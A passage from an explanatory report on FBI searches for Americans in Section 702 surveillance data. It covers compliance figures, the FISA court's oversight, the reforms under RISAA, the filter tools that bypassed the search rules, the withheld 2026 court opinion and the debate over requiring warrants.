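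Some of the other searches are harder to attribute to misunderstanding. An agent who had poor training and thought the standard allowed background checks had misunderstood it. But the Justice Department's lawyers later explained the standard to the FBI, and the FBI, apparently at management level, told them they were wrong. By then the FBI was defending a different rule, under which a person's membership in a group of interest was enough to justify a search.

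Before engineers in 2020 could have built an AI to check searches, someone with authority over both the FBI and the Justice Department would have had to decide which reading was right. Software that applied the FBI's reading perfectly would have let through the searches for homicide victims and arrested protesters. If it had applied the Justice Department's reading, FBI managers would have complained that it was blocking lawful searches.

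There is less evidence of deliberate misuse. Boasberg mentioned a small number of searches made for personal reasons, including a contract linguist's searches for himself, his relatives and other FBI employees.

The searches for protesters, campaign donors and suspects in the Capitol attack raise a more serious suspicion, that the FBI was targeting people for their politics, because the Church Committee had uncovered surveillance of political dissenters. But the reasons FBI staff gave concerned terrorism, foreign influence or crime, and the people they searched for were not all on one political side. This suggests that agents searched the database whenever a large group of people came to their attention, whatever its politics.

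However, the records are weak evidence against worse motives. Before the system changes, agents gave no written reason for most searches, and afterwards an agent could hide a bad reason by choosing an option from the menu. Even an honest agent could do harm by searching for protesters without grounds, since people may be less willing to protest if they think the FBI will look through their messages.

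The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded in 2014 that Section 702 would be a poor tool for monitoring political activists, because agencies may not target Americans or collect all of anyone's messages in the United States. That is a good argument about collection, but it is less reassuring about searches, because an activist's messages to a foreign target can still turn up in the data.

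### Why the court kept approving the program

The court had to decide whether the rules, as the FBI applied them, were reasonable, not whether the FBI had obeyed them every time. In 2019, 2020 and 2022, the judges reviewed a record of violations under an old system and the government's promises about a new one, and each time they gave the new system a chance. Each decision is easy to defend, but together they let the FBI keep breaking the rules for years while it made fixes.

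Delays in reporting made this worse. The FBI searched for the 133 protesters in June 2020, and the Justice Department first notified the court in April 2021. The court ruled that September, but the public could not read the order until July 2023. The FBI began searching for people in homicide reports more than four years before the court received notice of the practice in May 2021. By the time a judge could consider a violation, the government could usually say that it had changed the system.

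The judges also distinguished the searches from the collection. In its April 2023 opinion, the court noted that all three federal appeals courts to consider incidental collection had found it reasonable without a warrant. The compliance record on choosing targets was also very good. A judge who held the FBI responsible for its improper searches had little reason to stop the NSA from collecting messages abroad, especially when officials said the country's safety depended on that collection.

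The court depended on the government to learn about the violations. Its rules require the Justice Department to report any breach the government discovers, and ODNI's *26th Joint Assessment* (2022) explains that a joint oversight team reviews each incident before it goes to the court and Congress. The judges have no investigators who can check the FBI's search logs independently. When the pandemic kept Justice Department reviewers from doing their work, the court also learned less about violations.

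The reviewers reported the FBI's violations even though they belonged to the same department, and they told the court when the FBI disagreed. Without them, the judges would probably never have heard about the donors or the protesters. But the reviewers could also decide how much to tell the court. In 2021 they informally told it that future notices would leave out any FBI disagreement about whether a search was proper. The court had just learned from such disagreements that the FBI was applying the wrong standard.

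The court had stronger powers than it used. After 2018 it could have cut the number of FBI staff with access, as Contreras threatened to do, or refused the FBI's rules again. It could also have asked for random samples of searches, as it did for the NSA and CIA in 2025. The judges could have reviewed samples without supervising the FBI day by day, and they might have learned much sooner whether written reasons were making a difference.

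Judge Walton had been much tougher in 2009. Within seven weeks of learning about the NSA's alert list, he barred analysts from searching the phone records without the court's permission. His task was easier in one respect, because few NSA analysts had access to the records, whereas the FBI was running millions of searches a year, too many for the court's eleven judges to approve each one in advance.

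A narrower rule could have required approval only for certain searches, such as batch jobs with more than 100 names. Reviewers would have had far fewer of these to check, and each could do far more damage than a single search. In June 2021 the FBI began requiring its own lawyers to approve jobs of that size. The court doubted that this would be enough if the lawyers also misunderstood the standard.

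## What reduced improper searches

Between 2021 and 2024 the FBI changed its search systems, its approval rules and its penalties, and Congress wrote most of the changes into law. Improper searches fell sharply, but agents also ran far fewer searches overall, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better judgment.

The table shows how many searches for Americans the FBI ran in raw Section 702 data, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General and, for 2025, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. A term that agents searched several times counts once.

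| Year ending in November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

In 2022 the FBI ran about 25 times as many of these searches as the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center combined. By 2025 it ran slightly fewer than they did, although the agencies count in slightly different ways.

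### The new default and one user's batch jobs

In June 2021 the FBI changed its Data Integration and Visualization System so that a search left out raw Section 702 data unless the user chose to include it. It made the same change to its main system for surveillance data in August. The FBI also added a reminder for users who left the data out, in case they had meant to search it.

The FBI ran 3,171,012 searches for Americans between January and June 2021 but only 223,041 in the rest of the year, a fall of 93%. These figures add up to more than the yearly total, probably because they include repeated terms. In April 2022 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court called the new default "the only apparent explanation" for the decline.

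The Board's staff attribute almost all the searches in the first half of 2021 to several large batch jobs by one user, who was looking for possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat to critical infrastructure. Once those jobs ended, the total would have fallen a long way even under the old default. In June 2021, the FBI had also started requiring lawyers to approve large batch jobs.

A fairer comparison is between the year before the Russian case and the first full year under the new default. Searches fell 86% between those years, from 852,894 to 119,383. The default probably accounts for much of this fall, but the figures don't show how much was due to the batch rule and the other changes of 2021 and 2022. The default's effect on accidental searches is clearer, because the Inspector General found that it eliminated most of the violations by staff who did not know they were searching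 Section 702 data.

### Approval for batch jobs and sensitive searches

In September 2023 the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for all batch jobs, not just those of 100 or more searches. For example, an analyst who wants to search for the fifty contacts in a terrorist's phone from a foreign battlefield now needs an FBI lawyer's approval first.

FBI staff ran 51 batch jobs between March and May 2022, but only one in the six months after the FBI extended the rule. Justice Department reviewers had found tens of thousands of improper searches in batch jobs from 2019 to 2021. The reviewers check every batch job, and the Inspector General reports that after September 2023 they found only two searches that failed the query standard. The court had worried that FBI lawyers might also misunderstand the standard, but the low number is good evidence that they applied it properly.

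Staff have since resumed using batch jobs, which accounted for 673 searches in 2024 and 3,486 in 2025. Violations remained rare, so the approval rule did more than discourage staff from using batch jobs.

In March 2022 the FBI introduced a separate rule for sensitive searches. Agents needed approval from the Deputy Director, the FBI's second-highest official, and a senior FBI lawyer before searching for American public officials, political candidates, political organizations or journalists. For religious organizations and their leaders, a lawyer's approval was enough. Congress kept both requirements in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) of April 2024, with some changes to the categories.

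In the year after RISAA, reviewers found no sensitive searches that failed the query standard, but they found nine that lacked the necessary approval. Seven of these came from one request, which the agent had correctly marked as concerning the news media. A lawyer approved the request without reminding the agent to get the Deputy Director's approval too. The agent didn't ask for it, and then failed to mark the searches as sensitive in the search system.

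Paul Abbate, who was Deputy Director until January 2025, told the Inspector General that he had refused several requests because of how they would look or because the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way. Nobody can check how strict he was, because the FBI does not track requests that the Deputy Director turns down. The Inspector General recommended that it start, but the FBI objected that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The Inspector General replied that a spreadsheet would be enough to track them.

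RISAA also bars political appointees from approving sensitive searches or batch jobs. Dan Bongino, who became Deputy Director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee. The FBI told the Inspector General that it had appointed him to a career position, by the same process it used for earlier deputies, and that the Director is its only political appointee. Software that checked Bongino's formal status would therefore accept his approval, whether or not he was as independent as Congress intended.

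Sensitive searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, or from about 4% of all searches for Americans to about 11%. The FBI told the Board's staff that it had not formally studied the reason, but thought the likely causes were "significant operational need" and its own employees' growing familiarity with the rules. The totals do not separate politicians from journalists or clergy, so they can't show whether the FBI has become more interested in any of these groups.

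### Written reasons and penalties

In late 2021 the FBI began requiring agents to explain their searches in their own words, but agents could run a search first and explain it before reading the messages. Some found ways to read the messages without giving a reason. One employee labeled an American as a foreigner to skip the explanation. In September 2023 the FBI began requiring the reason before the search, which eliminated the workarounds that reviewers had found.

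About 9.4% of the searches the Justice Department reviewed failed the query standard in 2021, and 3.1% failed in 2022. In the year after RISAA, fewer than 1% failed. The Inspector General believes written reasons contributed to the improvement, as Judge Boasberg had expected in 2018. But the FBI also introduced mandatory yearly training and clearer guidance in 2022, and nobody has measured the effects separately.

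In June 2023 the FBI adopted penalties that increase with each negligent violation within two years. After the first, an employee loses access to FISA data until he has retrained. After a second, he must also have a lawyer approve all his searches for at least two weeks. After a third, the FBI conducts a full review of whether he should keep his access. The FBI refers suspected deliberate or reckless violations to its internal investigators.

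By November 2024 the FBI had decided more than 800 cases under these rules and found negligence in six. It had referred one employee for investigation of possible deliberate or reckless misconduct, and nobody had committed a second negligent violation.

However, an employee could lose access while waiting for a decision, and some waited for months. *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, states that anyone involved in a violation loses access immediately, but according to the Inspector General, suspension is not automatic, and officials sometimes waive it for minor mistakes such as typos.

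### Approval and audits for every search

RISAA requires a supervisor or an FBI lawyer to approve every search for an American in advance, unless the search could help prevent death or serious injury. The FBI chose a stricter rule that lets only lawyers give approval. The law also requires the Justice Department to audit every such search within 180 days. The FBI's own auditors check every search too. *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy*, another government fact sheet, explains that the law does not require this second audit.

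To search for the engineer in Ohio under these rules, the FBI agent would fill out a form and send it to a lawyer. Once the lawyer approved it, the agent would type the lawyer's name and the date into the search system. That system is too old for the FBI to add the form to it, so it appears to rely on the agent to enter the approval truthfully. In the first year, reviewers found 49 searches that met the query standard but had no lawyer's approval, almost half of which took place in the first two months.

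The software is stricter about searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. RISAA bans these, with exceptions for threats to life and for legal duties such as giving evidence to defendants. If an agent selects this purpose, the system blocks the search. Even if a lawyer has approved an exception, the agent has to ask technical staff to run it. The Board's staff report no improper searches of this kind since RISAA, but the block works only if the agent selects the true purpose. The FBI also uses the exceptions regularly. In 2025 it ran 1,081 such searches for Americans, including any repeats.

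### What the compliance rates measure

The Justice Department reviewed 9,089 searches for Americans that the FBI ran between 20 April 2024 and 20 April 2025, and found that 127 broke the rules. The Board's staff put the overall compliance rate at 98.66%, although the Inspector General's counts give 98.60%. The overall rate counts any breach of the search rules as a violation, including a missing approval. Only 68 searches failed the query standard, so 99.3% met it.

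| What went wrong | Searches |
|---|---|
| The agent mistyped the search term | 37 |
| The agent left out an approved limit or searched too broadly | 13 |
| The agent did not have enough facts to justify the search | 18 |
| The search met the standard but broke another rule, usually on approval | 59 |

The 18 searches made without enough facts, about one search in 500, most resemble the old violations, such as the searches for campaign donors and homicide victims. Typing errors are easier to forgive, but an agent who gets one letter of the engineer's address wrong could read a stranger's email.

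The audit covers only searches that agents labeled as being for Americans. Reviewers sampled 11,165 searches that agents had labeled as being for foreigners and found that 66 (0.6%) were for Americans. If the FBI ran 100,000 searches with the foreign label in a year, the same error rate would leave about 600 searches for Americans outside the audit. This estimate is rough because one user relying on outdated guidance made 37 of the 66 mistakes. The audit also missed searches that agents ran through a filter tool, which the FBI did not count as searches until 2025.

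Compliance rates from earlier years are hard to compare with these. Before RISAA, the Justice Department usually reviewed 20 to 30 field offices a year, looking at about 90 days of searches in each. It reached some small offices only once every four years, and the pandemic limited its reviews further. A single analyst could also skew the rate. Between December 2023 and May 2024, 5.29% of the FBI's searches broke the rules, but without one analyst's mistakes the figure would have been 1.61%.

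Batch jobs also distorted the older figures, which may overstate how many individual searches lacked a good reason. According to the Board's staff, if one search in a batch fails the standard, every search in the batch counts as improper. A job with fifty searches, two of them unjustified, would add fifty violations.

The FBI's internal auditors found that 82% of the searches they sampled from April 2020 to March 2021 met the standard, rising to 96% for July 2021 to March 2022. Their samples included searches of data collected under individual orders, so these figures are not directly comparable with the new rates either. All the evidence points to a large improvement, but its exact size is unknown.

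Agents also now run about one-sixteenth as many searches for Americans as in 2022, and they have probably given up more weak searches than strong ones. That could raise the compliance rate even if agents' judgment stayed the same. Privacy would still improve, because agents would search for fewer Americans without good grounds.

### Lawful searches that agents did not run

Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the Inspector General they were very worried that agents had stopped running searches they should run. They suggested that paperwork, repeated questions from auditors, or fear of punishment deterred agents. Some had heard colleagues call the penalties "FISA jail". Since many searches find nothing, an agent may decide that one is not worth the trouble.

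The evidence that agents became reluctant to run searches is mostly secondhand. The witnesses who run searches had heard about the problem from colleagues, but none said they were reluctant themselves. Nobody has formally studied why searches declined. The Inspector General's report does not identify a threat that the FBI missed as a result, but if an agent never ran a search, the FBI might not know what the search would have found.

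Some of the searches agents no longer run could have helped the Americans they concerned. *Section 702 by the Numbers* counts 786 searches for victims among the 7,413 in 2025. Suppose foreign hackers have stolen the engineer's password and are discussing it in messages the FBI already holds. If an agent decides searching for her is too much trouble, she might not be warned.

Searches for Americans rose by about a third between 2024 and 2025. Agents may have become more confident about the rules, or they may have had more cases that called for a search.

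The Justice Department also told the Board's staff of anecdotal evidence that some FBI employees were reading through Section 702 data by hand instead of searching it. The staff were concerned that this would be inefficient, but it could also be worse for privacy. Suppose the businessman's account holds 5,000 messages, twelve of them from the engineer. A search for her address would find those twelve. An agent who read the whole account would also see messages from other Americans, without needing the approval that a search requires. An AI that made searching too difficult could lead agents to read the data by hand too.

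Strict rules do not always discourage agents. Since June 2023, at least one medium-sized field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for every search of Section 702 data, including searches for foreigners. Witnesses there told the Inspector General that the lawyers could manage the work and that agents liked the "top cover" of a lawyer's approval, which gives them less reason to fear being blamed for a bad search.

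The FBI has also developed software called Query Assistant to help agents before they search. Agents enter the search term, purpose and reason, and the software rates the risk of breaking the rules as low, medium or high and explains the rating. It can compare a proposed search with violations the government has reported to the court. The FBI planned to launch it in August 2025 but had not decided how staff would use it.

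Several witnesses feared that requiring agents to use the tool would discourage searches even more. An agent might abandon a proper search because the software rated it high risk, when he could have fixed the problem by adding a missing fact. One witness also doubted that the ratings were accurate. Almost everyone the Inspector General interviewed thought staff would benefit from a place to practice writing searches without risking a real violation.

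### Who checks the searches now

The FBI unit that audits searches has few staff for the amount of work it does. During the Inspector General's review, it had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen positions vacant. The contract for the outside auditors was due to end in 2026. The Board's staff later reported that the team had seven auditors.

In March 2025 the FBI told its audit office that the office would become part of another division and lose its own assistant director, who resigned the next month. The auditors said their duties had not changed, but the Inspector General could not yet assess the effect of the move.

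The Justice Department's reviewers are independent of the FBI but have no direct access to its search systems and rely on the logs it sends them. Their legal duty to check every search for an American was due to end by 20 April 2026. The Inspector General recommended that they continue anyway, because the FBI's auditors lacked the staff and expertise to take over. In September 2025 the FBI replied that it would keep working with the department to review all these searches.

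The Inspector General was cautious about how long the improvement would last and could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past". The October 2025 report covers only the first year after RISAA, and the FBI had broken the rules for years before that. The Inspector General's staff also relied on the Justice Department's findings rather than judging individual searches themselves.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could have provided a more independent assessment, but it had lost its quorum. In December 2024 it had enough members to approve a new review of Section 702, but when the staff published their report in April 2026, the Board listed only one member, Beth Williams.

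The Board's staff agreed that compliance was high but took the main figures from the Inspector General. In March 2025, the court also found that the FBI seemed to be improving, after learning that 99.1% of searches sampled in 17 field divisions had met the standard. The Justice Department had reviewed those searches too. The three favorable assessments therefore depend largely on the Justice Department's judgment of which searches were proper.

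## Filter tools and the searches that were not counted

The Justice Department can check only the searches it knows about. For about ten years, the FBI's main system for surveillance data included a filter that could pick one American's messages out of a larger set of results. The FBI did not treat this as a new search, so agents could use it without the approval, written reason or audit that a search for an American now requires. In March 2026 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reportedly objected to similar tools at the FBI, the CIA and the NSA, but the government has kept the court's opinion secret.

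### How the filter worked

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes a "participants" filter, which let users choose from a list of people in contact with a target. If the target were a businessman abroad, for example, an FBI agent investigating him could pick from the people he had been in contact with.

1. The agent searches for the businessman's email address. The search has to meet the query standard, but it does not need a lawyer's approval because the businessman is a foreigner.
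2. The system returns 5,000 messages.
3. The agent opens a menu of everyone who exchanged messages with the businessman. A number beside each name shows how often that person appears. The engineer in Ohio appears twelve times.
4. The agent selects the engineer, and the system shows only her twelve messages.

If the agent had typed the engineer's address into the search box instead, he might have seen the same twelve messages and might also have seen a few more, because a direct search would include anything she wrote to other targets whose messages the FBI holds. But that search would have been a U.S.-person query, subject to all the rules that Congress and the FBI have added since 2018.

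| Safeguard | Direct search for the engineer | Filter before 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A lawyer approves the search in advance | The system did not ask for approval |
| Reason | The agent writes down specific facts | The system did not ask for a reason |
| Record | The system saves the search term | The system saved nothing |
| Audit | The Justice Department checks the search | Auditors had nothing to check |
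| Yearly total | The search counts | The search did not count |

The filter could also lead agents to Americans they had never heard of. To search for the engineer directly, the agent has to know her name or address, but the filter's menu would show it to him. He could also see from the numbers which of the businessman's contacts wrote most often. Agents could also start from an FBI case number. If a case covered thirty targets, the menu would presumably list everyone in contact with any of them.

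### How the Justice Department found it

The filter had been in the system since 2014, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That was four years before Congress defined the term "query" and told agencies to record their searches for Americans. When the FBI later added prompts for written reasons and approvals, it did not add them to the filter.

When Justice Department reviewers visit FBI field offices, they sometimes watch staff use the system. On one visit in August 2024, four months after RISAA became law, they noticed the filter and suspected that it was running new searches. They promptly told the court, which ordered further reports that September.

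The department sent the court an interim update in December and its conclusion on 7 February 2025. The department concluded that the filter did run new searches, and it told the FBI to switch the filter off. The FBI did so that month. It then changed the system to record each use as a search and show the agent the usual prompts. Later in 2025 the department decided that the new version followed the rules, and the FBI switched it back on.

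The department could not check the old searches because the system had kept no record of them. The department thought that if the first search was proper, "most, but not necessarily all" of the filtered searches probably met the query standard too, since they covered less.

But suppose the businessman also writes to his niece, an American student in Boston, about her wedding. The agent has good grounds to search for the businessman, but no reason to expect foreign intelligence in the niece's messages. If the agent picked her from the menu, he would be searching for an American without the specific facts that the standard requires.

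Agents might also have picked out journalists or politicians without the Deputy Director's approval, or looked only for evidence of a crime, which RISAA usually forbids. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reports that the department found no indication that they had. The department had little chance of finding out, because it had no records of the searches.

### What the court said in March 2025

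The court discussed the filter briefly in its opinion of 18 March 2025, which approved another year of collection. It noted the Justice Department's finding that choosing a participant ran a new search of the raw data, with that person's account as the search term, so the filter did more than sort the first search's results. The Board's staff add that in rare instances the filter could return messages that the first search had not.

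This reasoning depends on how the software worked. A different filter that only hid 4,988 of the 5,000 messages already on the agent's screen would leave the same twelve to read, without sending a new search to the database. The FBI's auditors use the term "post-query actions" for sorting, searching within results and some kinds of filtering, which suggests that the FBI does not regard every such step as a new search.

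The same opinion explains that the rules on searches for Americans are especially important because these searches usually reflect an interest in a particular American, "who necessarily was not a target of Section 702 acquisition". That reason applies equally to an agent who picks the engineer from a menu and one who types her address, since both are just as interested in her.

The court also discussed automatic alerts in an FBI system, which raised the same question as the filter. The alerts may have been running searches and labeling the results. The labels could cause the FBI to keep messages for too long, and the FBI could not tell which labels had come from alerts.

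One NSA system let analysts search Section 702 data with identifiers the agency was already using for collection under Executive Order 12333, without having to confirm that each search met the query standard. That presidential order on intelligence activities defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does, but the government argued that the NSA's policies eliminated this difference in practice. The government also warned that suspending the automatic searches would significantly degrade the NSA's intelligence reports. The court did not think the evidence fully supported the government's argument and demanded more information.

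### What has come out about the 2026 opinion

The public knows about the court's objections in its ruling of 17 March 2026 only from journalists, members of Congress and a few official remarks.

IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarizes reports by The New York Times and WIRED. According to the Times, the court found that narrowing results to one American's messages amounted to a search for that person. WIRED reported that the filters let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons and records.

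The Trump administration told Congress in talking points that the agencies had to "re-engineer the filter tools" to comply with the rules on searches for Americans, according to The American Prospect (2026), which cites the Times. This is better evidence than an anonymous source because it is the administration's own description of a ruling against it.

The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026) relays another part of the Times' reporting, in which a person familiar with the ruling said the FBI, the CIA and the NSA may not use filters that narrow results to a specific person in contact with foreigners. Both accounts could be right if the agencies have to stop using the tools until they rebuild them.

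RISAA's approval rule for searches covers only the FBI, but the other agencies have their own rules. The NSA's lawyers must approve an American's name or address before analysts use it to search the contents of messages, and the CIA requires a written reason. If analysts at either agency could get the same messages through a filter without these steps, the filter would let them bypass rules that the court had approved.

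The Justice Department is appealing the ruling, according to the Times, but no outcome is public. It is also unclear whether the agencies can keep using the filters during the appeal.

### The missed release date

Members of Congress could read the opinion once the Justice Department delivered it to them in April. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, wrote on 16 April that it "raises serious concerns" about how the FBI was applying Section 702, and that he would vote against renewal. He had also read a letter from Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, about a secret government interpretation of the law.

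At the end of April, in return for a short extension of Section 702, Wyden got the committee's leaders, Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, to agree to ask the administration to declassify the opinion within 15 days (The Intercept, 2026). In their letter, printed in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026), they wrote that they expected the opinion to be released in time to inform the Senate's debate.

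The administration did not release the opinion. In a letter to colleagues on 3 June, Wyden (2026) wrote that it described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. He could not explain them publicly, so he put the details in a classified letter and urged senators to read it before they voted.

The law then set a firmer deadline, giving the government 180 days from the ruling, until 13 September, to declassify the opinion or publish an unclassified summary of its legal conclusions. In July Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in writing that he expected to meet the deadline. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported on 24 September that the government had still released nothing. A year earlier, ODNI had published the March 2025 opinion after 178 days, just inside the limit.

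On 26 October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded the opinion and asked for an explanation by 6 November, naming the officials responsible for the delay. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has since sued ODNI to obtain the opinion. It was still secret when EPIC announced the lawsuit, during the session of Congress after the November elections.

The secrecy has helped the administration in the debate over renewal. In a fact sheet issued eight days after the ruling, the government reported that the FBI's searches for Americans were 98.9% compliant. IBTimes UK, citing WIRED, reports that none of the seven fact sheets on Section 702 issued that month mentioned the court's findings. FBI Director Kash Patel later told Congress that the FBI's searches were more than 99% compliant "per the FISA Court itself". His figure probably comes from the March 2025 opinion, which also describes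 the filter whose searches nobody had counted. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct.

### Did the filter do much harm?

The Board's staff think the privacy risk was probably "minimal", because the filter almost always showed agents part of what their first search had already found. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, takes a similar view in The Volokh Conspiracy. He describes a menu that helped agents narrow their results, and points out that the FBI now records and restricts use of the menu as though agents were running separate searches.

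A filter can protect privacy because it lets an agent find the engineer's messages without reading other people's. But the agent may never have intended to read all 5,000 messages, so without the filter, the engineer's twelve could have gone unread.

The same argument would apply to direct searches. The FBI already holds every message that a direct search can find, and agents may read through raw data by hand. If that made it harmless to pick out one American, there would be little reason to restrict direct searches. Congress restricted them because they make it so easy to single a person out.

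Critics see the filters as part of a pattern. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) accuses the FBI of evading RISAA in 2024 and argues that violations have continued with a second tool, "seemingly with DOJ's blessing". Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union said in Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) that the agencies find workarounds and the public learns of them only afterwards.

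The first filter does not look like a deliberate evasion, since the FBI had it for years before the rules it bypassed. That defense is weaker for any tool in use in 2026, because by then the Justice Department had known for more than a year that a filter could search for Americans. The favorable assessments do not cover the newer charge either. The Board's staff report and Baker's article both appeared on 2 April 2026, a week before the Times reported on the secret opinion, and the staff had examined the procedures approved in 2025.

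The Brennan Center also argues that the official totals and compliance rates are incomplete, and a small amount of filtering would change them. If agents across the country had used the filter a combined 15 times a day, each time to pick out a different American, the total for 2024 with those uses counted would have been roughly double the 5,518 searches the FBI reported.

The compliance rate is just as sensitive. Adding 1,000 unapproved filtered searches to those the Justice Department reviewed in RISAA's first year would cut the rate from 98.6% to 88.8%, even if all 1,000 met the query standard.

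The FBI left filtered searches out of its earlier totals too, so the steep fall in searches since 2021 may well be real. The omission would distort the trend only if agents used the filter more as direct searches became harder. They had a reason to do so after RISAA, but nobody can check whether they did. The FBI now counts filtered searches, which may explain part of the increase in 2025. If the Brennan Center is right about the second tool, the 2025 totals for the FBI, the NSA and the CIA are also incomplete.

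### What the opinion's release would settle

The opinion should show which tools the court objected to. The Brennan Center believes that the FBI replaced one filter with another, but the court may have been looking at a rebuilt version of the original. In that case, the repair that reassured the Board's staff and Baker was inadequate. If the court objected to a different tool, the Justice Department would have to explain why it missed or approved that tool.

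The opinion might also show whether the agencies only skipped approvals and records, or also searched for information about Americans without good reason. Wyden, who has read the opinion, describes it in a way that suggests serious wrongdoing, but he has long wanted stricter limits on Section 702. Cotton and Warner also had access to it, and both still supported renewal. The court approved another year of collection, but this does not prove that the problem was minor, because the court had also approved collection while the FBI was running hundreds of thousands of improper searches.

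The court's definition of a search would matter most for future software. If the Times is right, an agent searches for an American whenever he narrows his results to her messages, however the software does it. That could cover a filter that only hides other people's messages, and perhaps an AI summary of everything one person wrote. If the ruling depends instead on whether the software sends a new search to the database, engineers might find a way to give agents the same messages without falling under the rules. The Court of Review could still change the definition on appeal.

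A release would probably leave some facts hidden. When ODNI published the March 2025 opinion, it disclosed legal analysis but kept specific sensitive facts classified. If the newer filters also kept no records, even the judges may not know how many Americans' messages analysts read through them.

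## Requiring a judge's order before a search

Except in emergencies, the law now requires an FBI supervisor or lawyer, but not a judge, to approve each search for an American in raw Section 702 data. Critics want Congress to require a court order, as it already does before the FBI can wiretap an American. From 2018 to 2024 the law required one for a small group of searches, but as of September 2023 the FBI had never applied for one.

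### The order that Congress required in 2018

When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018, it added a rule known as Section 702(f)(2). The FBI had to get an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, based on probable cause, before reading the results of certain searches for evidence of a crime. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an agent needed an order only if all of these were true:

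- the search term identified a U.S. person
- the agent wanted only evidence of a crime, and not foreign intelligence
- the search was part of a *predicated* criminal investigation, meaning one the FBI had formally opened on the basis of specific facts
- the investigation had nothing to do with national security
- the search found messages, and the agent wanted to read their contents
- there was no emergency.

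Suppose the FBI had opened an investigation into whether the engineer in Ohio lied on a mortgage application. An agent searched the Section 702 data for her email address and found two messages. He could see that they existed but needed a court order to open them. Small changes to the case would have removed that requirement.

| Situation | Did the agent need an order? |
|---|---|
| The FBI has opened a mortgage fraud investigation | Yes |
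| The agent searches before the FBI opens an investigation | No |
| The investigation concerns parts for a foreign weapons program | No |
| The agent is also looking for foreign intelligence | No |
| The agent looks only at who wrote to her and when | No |

The rule therefore gave more protection to a fraud suspect than to someone the FBI had no grounds to investigate. It did not cover the search for 19,000 campaign donors, because the analyst claimed to be looking for foreign influence. It did not cover background checks on repair workers either, because the FBI was not investigating them for a crime. Those searches broke the query standard, but an agent who thought they were proper would have had no reason to go to a judge.

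The government reported a handful of cases in which the law required an order, and the FBI neither sought nor obtained one in any of them. The Brennan Center concludes that the FBI "has never complied with this requirement". That may be slightly too strong, because an agent who realized he needed an order and didn't open the messages would have complied without the court hearing about it.

The FBI's systems made the rule easy to miss. At first they did not record why an agent was searching for information about an American, so neither software nor a reviewer could easily distinguish a search made in a fraud investigation from one made to find spies.

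An agent who did know about the rule probably had little use for it. If he had probable cause to believe the engineer's emails contained evidence of fraud, he could ask an ordinary federal judge for a warrant to search her email account. The warrant would give him all her messages, while the Section 702 data would contain only those she had exchanged with foreign targets.

### The ban that replaced the order

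In 2024 Congress replaced the 2018 rule with a ban on FBI searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. The ban is stricter in that it bars agents from running the search at all, and it applies whether or not the FBI has opened an investigation. But neither of its two exceptions, for threats to life and for legal duties to preserve or hand over evidence, involves a judge.

The law is unclear about whether the ban protects only Americans. The provision's heading mentions searches for U.S. persons, but the text does not limit the ban to them. The FBI and the Justice Department apply it to searches for foreigners too.

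The FBI ran 114 crime-only searches in 2024. The Justice Department found one improper, which took place before the ban became law. The people involved included subjects of terrorism and spying investigations and defendants in a criminal conspiracy case.

Most of the 1,081 crime-only searches for Americans in 2025 were probably for *discovery*, the process by which prosecutors give defendants evidence relevant to their case. The Board's staff do not say how many searches came under each exception, but the FBI told them that it runs most crime-only searches as batch jobs and that it had more discovery obligations in 2025.

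A warrant would be a poor safeguard for these searches. A prosecutor may be looking for a message that would help clear the defendant, and cannot be expected to show probable cause that it exists. The defendant would also be worse off if the FBI did not look. Agents could use discovery as an excuse to read a defendant's other messages, but an audit of what they opened would be more likely to reveal that than a judge's approval in advance would.

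### Whether searching stored messages is a new search

Most searches for Americans seek foreign intelligence, so neither the 2018 rule nor the ban applies to those searches. The case of Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident of the United States, concerns whether the Constitution requires a warrant for these searches.

The authorities arrested Hasbajrami in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight from New York to Turkey. The government accused him of planning to join a terrorist group in Pakistan and fight American forces. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years. After he had started serving his sentence, the government disclosed for the first time that some of its evidence came from Section 702. The court let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He pleaded guilty again, on condition that he could appeal.

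In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the incidental collection of Agron Hasbajrami's messages. The targets were foreigners abroad, whom the Fourth Amendment does not protect. Once the government was lawfully collecting their emails, it did not need a warrant to continue just because one of the people writing to them was in the United States.

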